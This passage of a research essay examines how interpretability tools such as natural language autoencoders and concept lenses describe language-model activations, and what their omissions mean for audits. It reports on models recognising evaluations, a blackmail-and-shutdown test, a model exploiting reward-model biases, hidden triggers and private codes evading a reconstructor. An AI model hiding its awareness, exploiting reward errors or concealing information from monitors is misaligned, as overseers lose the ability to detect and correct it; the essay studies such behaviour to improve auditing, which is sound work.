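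The replies have been mixed. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" and said that it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

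The apparent progress since 2023 is also hard to measure. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 XL neurons, compared with 1.7% of all the model's neurons in 2023. But the methods and standards have changed. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi makes the same point about the more often quoted jump from 1.7% to 90%, where the model changed too.

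Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, a mixed vector could still have more than one unit in it. Description-based readers usually receive the vector that passes from layer to layer, called the *residual stream*. Neurons sit inside the layers, and their outputs are added to that vector. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata that neurons probably aren't in superposition, but expects something like it in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity and gives three ways a neuron can have several meanings without superposition.

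GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, but its residual stream has only 1,600 dimensions. If 70% of the neurons each have one main meaning, about 215,000 such neurons add their outputs to a space that can hold only 1,600 perpendicular directions. Many of those meanings may be duplicates, but unless nearly all of them are, the directions must overlap. Readable neurons can therefore coexist with superposition in the vectors that readers describe, and may require it.

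If neurons are the real units, an SAE's decoder direction is at best a summary of what many neurons contribute. A researcher could then build mixed vectors from the outputs of two neurons instead, but a complete description of such a vector would still have to name both neurons' contributions.

### Blends, shared parts and tax law

Suppose two SAE directions are compounds, "morning coffee" and "coffee shop", each made of two perpendicular parts in equal amounts. Their sum contains "coffee" at twice the weight of "morning" or "shop", and "coffee" accounts for two-thirds of the squared length. A description that mentions only "coffee" names the largest component, but a strict judge who expects both compound labels would fault it. The overlap would show up as a cosine of 0.5 between the two decoder directions.

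Features with related labels don't always have such an overlap, since Meng and colleagues' three related pairs had low cosines. A pair like "lessons learned" and "lessons" may still function as one unit in the model, but the geometry of their directions doesn't show it.

When two features form a compound or lie on a circle, the error from merging them tends to be a description of a third concept, such as Einstein, Tuesday or morning coffee. But the failure at issue here is a description that names one of the two concepts intact and omits the other. Shared ingredients and near-duplicate directions can produce that failure, as can a small weight on one of two features on a circle, but the rest of this evidence is mostly about blends.

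These arguments don't apply to cooking and tax law. People seldom write about both in the same passage, so a compound entry would help an SAE almost not at all, and there is no reason to expect the two to lie on a common circle. Each may well be a compound itself. But even if cooking breaks down into food and heat, and tax law into money and statutes, a description that mentions only cooking leaves out two of the four parts and, at equal weights, half of the sum's squared length. The choice of dictionary changes how many items are missing, but the description still omits tax law.

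There is also direct evidence that models can keep some concepts apart. Mueller and colleagues pushed two SAE features at once and found nearly additive effects, which would be hard to explain if the model had fused the two. Their concepts, such as tense and sentiment, vary independently in ordinary text, as cooking and tax law do.

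## Tests that tell the explanations apart

If a reader dropped a concept, another method should find it in the same vector, but if the two features were never separate, that method should find a blend too. Researchers may also disagree about whether a bare sum of two directions behaves like a real activation, which holds many features at once. Experiments can address both points, though some of the obvious ones are less informative than they look.

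### Probes and direct questions

For a mixed vector, a linear probe with weights w gives the reading

w·h = a(w·f₁) + b(w·f₂)

Adding f₂ always changes the reading by b(w·f₂), whatever f₁ is and however large its weight, so one concept can't mask another in a linear probe's reading. But probing a bare sum adds little, because we can calculate this change without making the mixture. Probes are more useful on natural activations, whose contents nobody knows in advance.

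A probe may also find information that the model isn't disposed to express in words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) studies this with a tool called the *J-lens*. For each token in the vocabulary, the J-lens finds the direction that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. Ranking the tokens by how well their directions match an activation gives a list of words that the model is disposed to produce.

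In one experiment, researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue passages with lines of roughly equal width. The model broke its lines in about the right place, which requires some record of their length, but almost no numbers appeared near the top of the J-lens list. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and replacing them with other numbers changed the answer. The same replacement had no effect on the line breaks. A probe for line length would probably work in both cases. If a reader built from the same model failed to mention the length, the cause could be how the model stores it.

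An activation oracle can answer a direct question, such as whether the vector contains the concept of deadlines, but the question itself names the missing concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an oracle asked whether the model took a user to be a Russian speaker could guess. Rewording the questions shifted their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction, and the oracles sometimes gave confident answers that were made up.

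Suppose an oracle is asked whether a vector contains "deadlines", and it outputs "yes" for 80% of the vectors that do and 60% of those that don't. If half the vectors contain deadlines, a "yes" raises the probability that deadlines is present from 50% to only 57%. If the oracle output "yes" for only 5% of the vectors without deadlines, a "yes" would raise the probability to 94%. A researcher therefore also has to ask about decoys, which are concepts absent from the vector, and these should be as closely associated with coffee as deadlines is.

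A less leading question is "What else does this vector contain?", which implies that there is something more without naming it. Asking it about vectors with only one feature would show how often the oracle invents a second.

### Subtracting the dominant concept

Another test is to subtract the dominant concept and have the reader describe what is left. For a bare sum, this only repeats the single-feature test. Subtracting a·f₁ leaves b·f₂, which the reader rescales to its usual length, so the input is the same as if the researcher had injected f₂ alone.

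Subtracting the dominant concept in stages is more informative. In f₁ + 0.3·f₂, where f₁ is coffee and f₂ is deadlines, removing half of the coffee component raises the ratio of deadlines to coffee from 0.3 to 0.6, and removing 70% makes the two equal. The stage at which deadlines first appear in the description shows how strong the deadlines component must be, relative to coffee, for this reader to name it.

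The same procedure can reveal features that aren't separate. If the days of the week lie on a circle, Monday plus 0.3 times Wednesday points closest to Monday. As the researcher gradually removes Monday, the vector turns towards Tuesday and then towards Wednesday. A reader that follows the geometry would name Tuesday partway through, even though nobody added it. We wouldn't expect this from a reader that just drops the weaker of two separate concepts.

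The method of subtraction matters when the two directions overlap. A common method removes everything along f₁, which leaves b(f₂ − c·f₁), where c is the cosine between the two features. The cosine between this remainder and f₂ is √(1 − c²), which is 0.98 when c is 0.2 but only 0.44 when c is 0.9. With near-duplicates, the reader therefore gets a vector that no longer closely resembles f₂. Solving for both weights together and subtracting only a·f₁ avoids this problem. Gurnee and colleagues use the same joint calculation to swap the amounts of two J-lens directions in an activation.

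Subtracting a few concepts from a natural activation may change very little. In the earlier example of 51 strong features and one weak one, the weak feature accounts for 0.18% of the squared length. If an NLA's text names five of the strong features and a researcher subtracts them all, the weak feature's share rises to only 0.20%, so it would not be surprising if a second text still omitted it. The researcher would have to repeat the process many times, as matching pursuit does, and correctly match the text to SAE directions in every round.

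The NLA's reconstructor offers a shortcut, because its output estimates everything the text conveys. A researcher could subtract this output from the activation and pass the remainder to the verbalizer, although the remainder would be unlike anything in the verbalizer's training data. Some evidence suggests that reconstructors produce usable directions. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the NLA's text to be about a mouse, reconstructed both versions and added the difference to the activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half of the time.

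The reconstructor can also help show why a verbalizer omitted a concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from NLA texts and found that removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one, though the results for single texts were noisy. One could do the reverse and add a sentence about deadlines to a text that mentions only coffee. If this brings the reconstruction closer to the original than adding a sentence about a decoy does, mentioning deadlines would have earned a higher reward, and the verbalizer failed to do so. If it makes no difference, the reconstructor can't use the information, and training didn't reward the verbalizer for including it.

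### Scoring a list of candidates

A reader that writes freely can report a concept only if it generates that concept itself. A researcher can remove this requirement by supplying candidate concepts and measuring how well each one matches the vector. Coffee and deadlines then get separate scores.

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, developed a method of this kind called *Concept Lens*. They wanted to read concepts that take several tokens, such as "black hole". The J-lens scores one token at a time, so it may show only "black", which could also be the start of "black coffee". Their method has three steps:

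1. Take promising first tokens from the J-lens list and have the model complete them, with the original prompt in view. Keep up to 25 candidates at each layer.
2. Put each candidate into a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember it and then states that the capital of France is Paris. The activations on this unrelated sentence carry traces of the concept. Subtract their usual values and take a weighted average to get a direction for the candidate.
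3. Compare this direction with the original activation, and rank the candidate against the others and every token in the vocabulary.

The score does not depend on how likely the model is to write the phrase. This is an advantage over readers that generate text, because familiar word associations can override what the injected activation contains, according to earlier work that Gong and colleagues cite.

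The tests of Concept Lens used 2,400 incomplete sentences and five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Completing each sentence required a concept that the sentence didn't name. For example, one described the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, so completing it with "event horizon" required the concept of a black hole. A test counted as a success if the concept ranked in the top ten at any layer in a range chosen beforehand.

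| Method | Average success rate | Range with the right concept added to the list |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with the J-lens | 36.6% | 80–99% |
| Concept Lens with the R-lens, a variant that reads early layers better | 54.5% | 82–96% |
| Template Lens, which uses a fixed list of 38,400 concepts | 21.7% | 68–81% |

Most failures therefore came from never proposing the right concept. Description-based readers may omit concepts for the same reason, and if so, a scored list would be a good way to check them. But the scores are generous, because a concept counted if it reached the top ten at any one layer.

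Gong and colleagues also checked that the ranking depended on the activation. They took pairs of sentences with different hidden concepts and swapped their activations, keeping the candidates and their directions fixed. With the correct activation, the expected concept was in the top ten in 61–87% of cases, depending on the model. With the other sentence's activation, this fell to 1–10%, so the ranking did not depend only on which concepts suited the prompt. In another check, on 37 pairs of concepts with the same first token, the method ranked the right concept higher for both sentences in 19 to 26 pairs.

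In a third check, which came close to testing a mixed vector, the researchers split 500 ordinary words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and looked for the whole word whose J-lens direction was the closest match. The direction that Concept Lens derived from the split word matched the right word 98.0–99.8% of the time. The average of the two pieces' directions, which is equivalent to a sum at equal weights, did so only 23–67% of the time. A sum of two parts can thus point to a third concept, but it is often a poor substitute for the model's own representation of the whole.

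Concept Lens would be easy to adapt to mixed vectors by skipping the proposal step and supplying a list that contains coffee, deadlines and decoys. If s₁ and s₂ are a candidate's scores on f₁ and f₂ before the final rescaling, its score on the mixture is proportional to

a·s₁ + b·s₂

The proportionality factor is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. As with a probe, the dominant concept can't lower the weaker concept's score, but the dominant concept's relatives can outrank the weaker concept. Suppose "coffee" scores 1 on f₁, ten relatives such as "espresso" score 0.5, and "deadlines" scores 0 on f₁ and 1 on f₂. With weights of 1 and 0.3, "deadlines" scores 0.3 and comes twelfth, outside the top ten. Comparing that score with the 0 it gets from f₁ alone is a better test than checking its rank.

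Gong and colleagues labelled only one concept per sentence, so their results don't show how well the method finds everything in an activation. They also note that a model may get the answer without representing the concept they expected.

### When one answer displaces another

In a further experiment, Gong and colleagues added a second concept to activations that already contained one. They took pairs of sentences that asked for the same property of different things, and added the direction for one sentence's hidden concept while the model processed the other. They took the strength of the addition from an ordinary run of the sentence the concept came from, so it was not arbitrarily large.

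When the researchers added J-lens directions, the added concept's answer reached the top ten in 20–58% of trials. The original answer stayed in the top ten in 8–49% of trials, although the researchers had not removed the original concept. When they added a random direction of the same strength, the original answer stayed in the top ten in 90–97% of trials. With J-lens directions, both answers were in the top ten together in 3–18% of trials.

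Mueller and colleagues found that two added features had nearly additive effects on linear probes. This is compatible with Gong and colleagues' result, because probes measure each concept separately, while an answer's rank depends on how the other possible answers score. A mixture may therefore have additive effects on probes but still lead the model to favour one concept when it produces words. However, Gong and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that a description would omit a concept, because their sentences had room for only one answer and a description can name two concepts. They also made the addition at several layers, and later layers may have changed the original concept.

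### Several concepts in a real activation

Texts about natural activations can mention more than one possibility. In a toy test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 answered 42. The NLA's texts described the model as knowing about the reward, suspecting a test, and still weighing odd and even answers.

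This is evidence against the idea that NLAs can report only one of two competing concepts. But odd and even are closely related, and a single feature for an undecided choice could produce the same text. The researchers did test the part about the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the texts for one token of the system prompt, turned the edits into a direction, and added it to the activation at that token. The model then gave odd answers more often than it did with a random direction. This supports the claim that the activation encoded the reward, but doesn't show that odd and even were separate components. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt and didn't seem to be reproducible through the public version of the model.

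In a broader check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLA texts with the active SAE features. They report strong agreement, though they say it is hard to measure because the texts often contain more specific claims than SAE features can support. They checked whether active features supported the claims in the text, which tests the texts' accuracy. Measuring omissions would require starting from the active features and counting how many the text mentions. A text that correctly names one feature and omits 20 would do badly on that count but well on the check they ran.

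The reverse check would also miss some concepts, because an SAE can lack a feature for a concept that appears in an NLA's text. In the earlier case of the model trained to exploit errors in its reward system, the NLA's texts referred to known biases of reward models. An SAE trained at the same layer on similarly general data had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the broader concept of reward-model biases.

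The layer also matters. The NLA that mentioned reward-model biases read activations from just before the middle of the model. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through didn't mention them, although they often mentioned the model's particular habits. Earlier work with SAEs had also failed to find features for reward-model bias at later layers. The concept may not be present in a readable form at those layers, in which case the texts didn't omit anything.

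Gong and colleagues saw a similar effect when they compared their method with Oracle Lens, which uses a trained language model to describe activations. At layer 44 of one model, all the methods named the expected concept in under 3% of cases. Gong and colleagues say this was expected because first tokens become readable mainly around layers 50 to 60. A second method can therefore confirm an omission only if it reads the same layer and token as the first.

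To find out whether a failure on bare sums carries over to real activations, a researcher could test the same two features in increasingly natural vectors:

- a bare sum of the two directions;
- the same sum added to an average activation;
- a natural activation that contains coffee, with the deadlines direction added;
- an activation from a passage about both, at a token where separate probes detect each one.

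If the reader omits deadlines only when describing the bare sum, the likely cause is that the sum is too unlike the reader's training data. If it also omits them when describing the last activation, the problem matters for actual audits. The steps in between would help locate the cause, although the last step gives up control over the weights.

### How many concepts fit into words

Gurnee and colleagues use the name *J-space* for the part of an activation that a model can report. They compare it to the *global workspace* of neuroscience, a limited store whose contents are available to many processes in the brain. They represent the J-space as a sum of a small number of J-lens directions, with about 25 meaningfully active at a time. The J-space accounted for no more than 10% of the variance in activations, and they observed some competition for entry into it.

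A capacity of 25 is far too large to explain why a reader would name only one of two concepts. It may matter more for crowded activations, because several directions can belong to the same idea, so 25 directions may represent considerably fewer concepts. For example, when the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, the J-lens showed "orange", "lemon" and "fruit", along with "thoughts" and "imagine". The figure also counts what is active inside the model, which doesn't predict how many concepts a text will mention.

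The more important finding for mixed vectors is that only a small part of a concept's direction may be reportable. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude about individual concepts, calculated a direction for each from the activations, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically accounted for 6–7% of the variance. They then had the model think of something in a category, such as a sport, and tried to change what it named. Swapping the inside parts of two concepts moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the outside parts at the same strength.

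This suggests that a feature's weight may be a poor guide to whether a reader will name it. Suppose the reportable (J-space) part makes up 10% of the squared length of the coffee direction and 2% of the deadlines direction. At equal weights, coffee's reportable part is √5, or about 2.2, times as long, so deadlines would need about 2.2 times coffee's weight to match it. A linear probe could detect both easily, but the reader might keep naming coffee even when deadlines had somewhat more weight. Measuring the J-space part of each SAE direction before mixing them would test this.

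The result comes from Claude models reporting on their own thoughts, but a verbalizer gets further training, which may teach it to use the rest of the activation. If the J-space part of a feature predicts what an untrained reader omits but not what a trained one omits, training has at least partly removed the limit.

### Predictions for each explanation

The explanations predict different changes in the results as a researcher varies the mixture. In the table, f₁ is the dominant feature and f₂ the subordinate one. An asterisk marks a prediction for which there are published data from a similar experiment.

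| Change to the mixture | Both features can be recovered | The reader drops the weaker one | They were never separate units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower weight for f₂ | Another method's reading of f₂ falls in proportion to the weight | The text stops naming f₂ below a certain ratio* | The text names a blend near equal weights* and only f₁ at low ratios |
| More closely related concepts | Recovery gets worse only if the directions also lie closer together* | Fewer omissions, because one phrase can cover both | More blends and third concepts* |
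| Longer vector | No change, unless the method has a threshold | No change after rescaling, but a very weak injection hides both concepts* | No change |
| More features added | Recovery works until false readings hide f₂* | The text names about the same number of concepts as before | The number of names grows slowly if the features share parts |

None of the marked cells comes from a full test on pairs of SAE features. The data for lower weights come from Bazzani and Mossing, whose NLA named a secret word less often as they averaged over more tokens. The blends at equal weights are phrases like "morning coffee" from Meng and colleagues, who did not vary the ratio and used single directions in their strength tests. Costa and colleagues varied the overlap between directions, but in artificial data with only 20 features. The third concepts are answers like "Italy" from Blasi Núñez and colleagues,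 whose analogies also subtract a word. Mueller and colleagues used probes to read four concepts from one activation, but did not test how many concepts they could add before the probes failed.

The explanations in the first two columns can both be true, since a reader can drop a feature that another method recovers. The best test of the third uses two unrelated features with nearly perpendicular directions, such as cooking and tax law. If the reader names each feature when it is given alone but omits tax law when the two are added at equal weights, a blend is an unlikely explanation.

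Adding more features at equal weights would show whether an NLA's texts name no more than about five concepts, as its warm-start summaries did. If the texts omit one of two features as often as they omit five of ten, the length of the summaries is not the cause of the omissions.

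## What an omission means for trusting a description

A faithful description is both *sound*, meaning that everything it names is in the activation, and *complete*, meaning that it names everything the activation contains. If a researcher adds the coffee and deadlines features at equal weights and the reader's text mentions only coffee, the text is sound but not complete, because it omits half of what the activation contains.

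A description can easily be sound without being complete, or the reverse. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that a statement like "the model is processing text" is true of every activation. Such a statement is sound but omits almost everything. A text that lists all 65,536 labels of an SAE dictionary omits nothing that the dictionary covers, but if 50 features are active, fewer than one label in a thousand is right.

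A description's completeness and accuracy both concern the activation, but researchers can usually check the description only against the passage the model was reading. An activation need not encode every detail of the passage, so a description that leaves out a name may not have omitted anything the activation encodes. A false statement about the passage may also be a correct report of how the model misread it.

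*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* sets a higher standard, under which a description is faithful only if it correctly states the role an activation plays in producing the output. A description that names both coffee and deadlines would fail this standard if it wrongly stated that deadlines affected the answer.

### False claims in NLA texts

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the input supported the claims in the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions of ordinary text. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into checkable claims and judge each one against the passage, though the judge made some mistakes. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that the judge found support for 64% of claims about themes, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Most of the false claims were still related to the passage. For example,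 the description of a text about Korean historical records cited a particular chronicle that the text never mentions.

In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' runs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training. Later work on smaller models found that it rose. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* retrained the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on a fifth of the usual documents. A judge scored the texts' claims for truth, giving partial credit for partly true ones. The average score fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training.

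Lek, Xia and colleagues retrained NLAs for three models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) and also found that the share of unsound claims rose as reconstruction improved. For the four NLAs Anthropic had released for open models, the passage contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of claims. This standard is strict, because a guess about what comes next would count as unsupported even if it accurately described what the model was predicting.

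Lek and colleagues also measured how much a reader could learn from the same descriptions. A language model that saw only the description correctly answered 79–86% of questions about the passage's topic, tense, sentiment and similar properties. It picked the true continuation out of ten candidates 97–99% of the time. So the descriptions were informative even though most of their claims were unsound. In one example, the passage gives Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the NLA's description contains "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". A reader would correctly learn that the passage is about a person's real name, but would get the name wrong.

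These scores don't establish completeness either. The questions covered a fixed set of properties, and the judge chose from a list of answers, which helps the judge in the same way that a direct question helps an activation oracle. A text could score well on every question and still omit a concept that nobody asked about. Improving soundness can even make omissions worse. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy, their NLA named fewer of the injected concepts.

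Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee either property. In another run for *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Claude wrote deliberately false summaries for the warm start. The judge gave the resulting NLA's claims an average score of only 0.7%, but its FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal NLA. Claude had still quoted the last word of each passage correctly, which may explain much of why the FVE stayed high. An NLA whose warm-start summaries kept only the paragraph about the last token reached 0.67. If most of the reconstruction depends on that paragraph, a verbalizer can leave out a concept from the wider context with little effect on FVE.

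### Deleting, changing and rewording claims

An auditor can't reliably use the reconstructor to check whether a particular claim is true, because the difference between the effects of deleting true and false claims was too noisy to judge individual cases. In the same tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a false claim related to the passage hurt reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one. Naming the wrong Korean chronicle still indicates that the passage is about Korean history, so training does little to discourage the error.

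*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) changed claims instead of deleting them. The test replaced each of 1,517 specific claims in texts from a released Qwen NLA with a false alternative and checked whether the reconstruction got clearly worse. The reconstruction did so for only about 2% of the claims. This is a lower bound on the share of grounded claims, because the method isn't very sensitive. In a related check, it picked out a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the test detected grounded claims at that rate, the true share would be about 7%.

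Many of the details may not have been in the activation. Dingeto found that probes recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general subject. If the details were absent, omitting them would have been correct, and the NLA's mistake was inventing them.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a similar contrast. It used the reconstructor from a Qwen2.5-7B NLA to score descriptions by how closely their reconstructions matched a given activation. The activation's own description scored better than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored better than copies of itself in which another model had changed one claim, such as "trademark" to "copyright", only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points, so this result is hardly distinguishable from chance.

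But the test depends on the NLA's original text being true. Lek and colleagues found that the passage did not support 93% of claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. If the original claim was already false, there is no reason to expect the reconstructor to favor it over another false one, so a result near 50% is weak evidence about whether the reconstructor can detect the truth.

A true and informative statement can also fail to improve reconstruction. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal", when true, rules out two of the four directions. But the reconstructor must return a single vector, and left and right cancel out on average, so its expected squared error is 2 with or without the description. A verbalizer could therefore omit the statement without increasing the error. Their alternative,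 Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it use the text to help remove the noise, which makes such statements useful. In their experiments, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in informativeness, and unsound claims increased less than in ordinary training.

The reconstructor could in principle be using a code hidden in the wording. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. These changes lowered FVE only slightly, and the gap didn't widen with training, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. Summarising the texts lowered FVE a lot, and so did rewriting them to remove contradictions. The drop after removing contradictions suggests that even some of the contradictory claims were helping the reconstructor.

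Auditors often have a language model summarise many NLA texts at once. The summary test shows that summarising discards information about the activation, so when a concept is missing from the summary, an auditor has to check the full texts before concluding that the verbalizer omitted it.

An NLA can still develop a private code. In Dingeto's artificial test, small models read stories and marketplace descriptions built from templates, so the contents of each text were known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the NLA developed false wordings that its own reconstructor relied on but a separately trained one mostly couldn't use.

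The same test provides some evidence on completeness. In the marketplace texts, the NLA correctly stated only 15–26% of the facts, though they could be decoded from the activations 55–72% of the time. It filled in every item confidently, often with the wrong value, so an incomplete reading looked like a false claim rather than an omission.

### When the descriptions miss a spoken suspicion

Omissions matter most in audits for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this in Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and had the NLA describe the activation at each. A language model then graded the descriptions,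 and the researchers counted a transcript as aware if at least one grade was positive. The grader agreed 97% of the time with two of the researchers, who graded 186 descriptions by hand.

On 10 of the 16 evaluations, this method found awareness in more than 5% of transcripts. On 7 of those 10, the model never voiced suspicion. The researchers treated a rate of around 5% as noise because the method had flagged 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts from real use, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic's summary of the NLA research gives a rate of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

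Nobody can observe whether the model believed it was in a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. Adding a vector for evaluation awareness to the model's activations raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise. This is good evidence that the mentions track something in the model, but it doesn't show how often the NLA misses existing awareness.

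An NLA description can miss a lot, as one evaluation showed. In the blackmail test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. This was the only evaluation in which the model expressed suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and the NLA descriptions mentioned suspicion less often than the transcripts did. An auditor who relied on the descriptions would have underestimated how often the model wrote that it was suspicious.

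Sampling partly explains the omission. If a model expresses its suspicion in 30 tokens of a 3,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss it about 60% of the time. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked at tokens right next to the stated suspicion, and the descriptions there didn't mention awareness either.

It's unclear why. The activations at those tokens may not encode the suspicion at the layer the NLA reads, in which case the descriptions didn't omit anything. Or the verbalizer may have dropped it in favour of the text's topic or format. A probe for evaluation awareness at the same layer and tokens would help distinguish these explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues leave the question to future work and recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. Counting a transcript as aware after one positive description is arbitrary and magnifies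 errors. If one description in a thousand wrongly signalled awareness, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware from errors alone.

### How much a silence is worth

What a silence shows depends on two rates: how often the reader names a concept when it is present, and how often it does so when the concept is absent. Take invented rates of 20% and 2%, and an auditor who thinks it 50% likely that the concept is present. After one description that doesn't mention it, the probability is

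0.8 / (0.8 + 0.98) = 0.45

so the auditor has learned very little. A mention would have raised the probability to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.02), or 91%. With these rates, a mention is strong evidence and a silence is weak.

Many silences could add up to something stronger. After ten independent descriptions without the concept, the probability is

0.8¹⁰ / (0.8¹⁰ + 0.98¹⁰) = 0.12

An auditor who samples ten texts from the same activation cannot treat them as independent evidence, because the 20% may be an average over activations that differ greatly. Suppose that the reader names the concept 38% of the time in half of the activations that contain it, and only 2% of the time in the other half, perhaps because the concept is subordinate there. Ten texts that omit the concept then lower the probability that it is present to 34%, rather than the 12% that independent texts would give. More samples can never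 bring it below a third, because the reader's texts for the second kind of activation look just like its texts for activations without the concept.

A reader like SAEVerbalizer always takes the most probable next word, so ten attempts produce the same text and count as one piece of evidence. Descriptions of different tokens are better evidence, but neighbouring tokens share much of their content, and the reader may miss the concept wherever it occurs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information can't be put into words at all. For example, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it, in which case its omission from a description would not be evidence that it is absent.

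The result also depends on how common the concept is. If only 1% of activations contain it, a mention raises the probability that it is present to just 9%, given the same two rates. An auditor who searches thousands of activations for a rare kind of deception should therefore expect most mentions of it to be false.

### What NLAs have found in audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise auditors to read NLA texts for themes, to give more weight to claims that recur across tokens, and to confirm findings by other methods. They tested whether recurring claims are more reliable by running the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage. Claims about the final token's activation were more likely to be true if they had also appeared at earlier tokens.

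Ignoring claims that appear only once improves soundness, possibly at the expense of completeness. An auditor who does this will miss a concept that is present at only one token, because it can't recur, and a subordinate concept that the verbalizer rarely names, because it will usually look like a stray claim.

The advice worked well in one case from the audit of Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA texts referred to that language long before the model switched to it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. In one conversation, the texts mentioned Russian before the user brought up vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". These results led them to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt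 into English but left the response in the original language.

In another case, a tool had been rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. A separate method that traces the effects of SAE features on the output supported this.

In a more systematic test, an auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 examined the variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits known errors in its reward system, and had to discover this underlying motive. With an NLA but no access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12–15% of the time, according to Anthropic's summary. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA mainly helped the agent connect the model's odd habits to their common cause. It didn't significantly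 increase the number of habits found, and it gave no benefit when the agent could search the pretraining data and find documents about the motive.

That is an improvement, but at least 85% of the audits with an NLA still failed. If an agent finds 15% of hidden motives and never reports one by mistake, an audit that finds nothing lowers the probability of a hidden motive only from 50% to 46%. The NLA is therefore much better for finding possible motives to investigate than for showing that a model has none.

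### Where the words come from

A description can be correct without coming from the model's own processing. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) defines *privileged* information as information available from a model's internals but not from its input and output. The paper tests two earlier readers on models with 8 billion parameters. LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without such training.

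In the first experiment, the readers had to supply facts such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1, LIT averaged 64% over six tasks and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also scored 64% when it received only the original text and the question. A high score on these tasks therefore doesn't show that a reader got any information from the activations that the text didn't already provide.

The second experiment tested whether the readers could simply be recovering the input. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the original text from a layer's activations, then had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from that reconstruction. This method roughly matched LIT on most tasks.

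For the third, they trained a model on invented facts about fictional people, such as each person's favourite drink, and tested whether readers that hadn't been trained on these facts could recover them from its activations. Both readers scored zero on all six kinds of fact. The researchers then trained the reader, but not the model under study, on the facts. LIT's answers matched the invented facts 12–45% of the time, depending on the kind of fact, although the activations couldn't have contained them. Each kind of fact had at most ten possible values, so chance may explain some of the matches, but the reader could clearly answer from its own knowledge.

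Li and colleagues didn't test NLAs, and other readers may do better. The activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues did better on similar invented facts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all their tests of informativeness. They add that a verbalizer could infer things the activation doesn't encode, though they suspect it is less able to do this than a model that sees the whole text.

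The criticism also applies to the auditing result. Because the NLA started as a copy of the model under audit, its weights already held knowledge of the documents about reward errors. The phrase "known reward model biases" in its text may therefore have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights. The source hardly matters for discovering the motive, because both lead back to the audited model, but a claim about what the model was representing at a particular token depends on the phrase having come from the activation.

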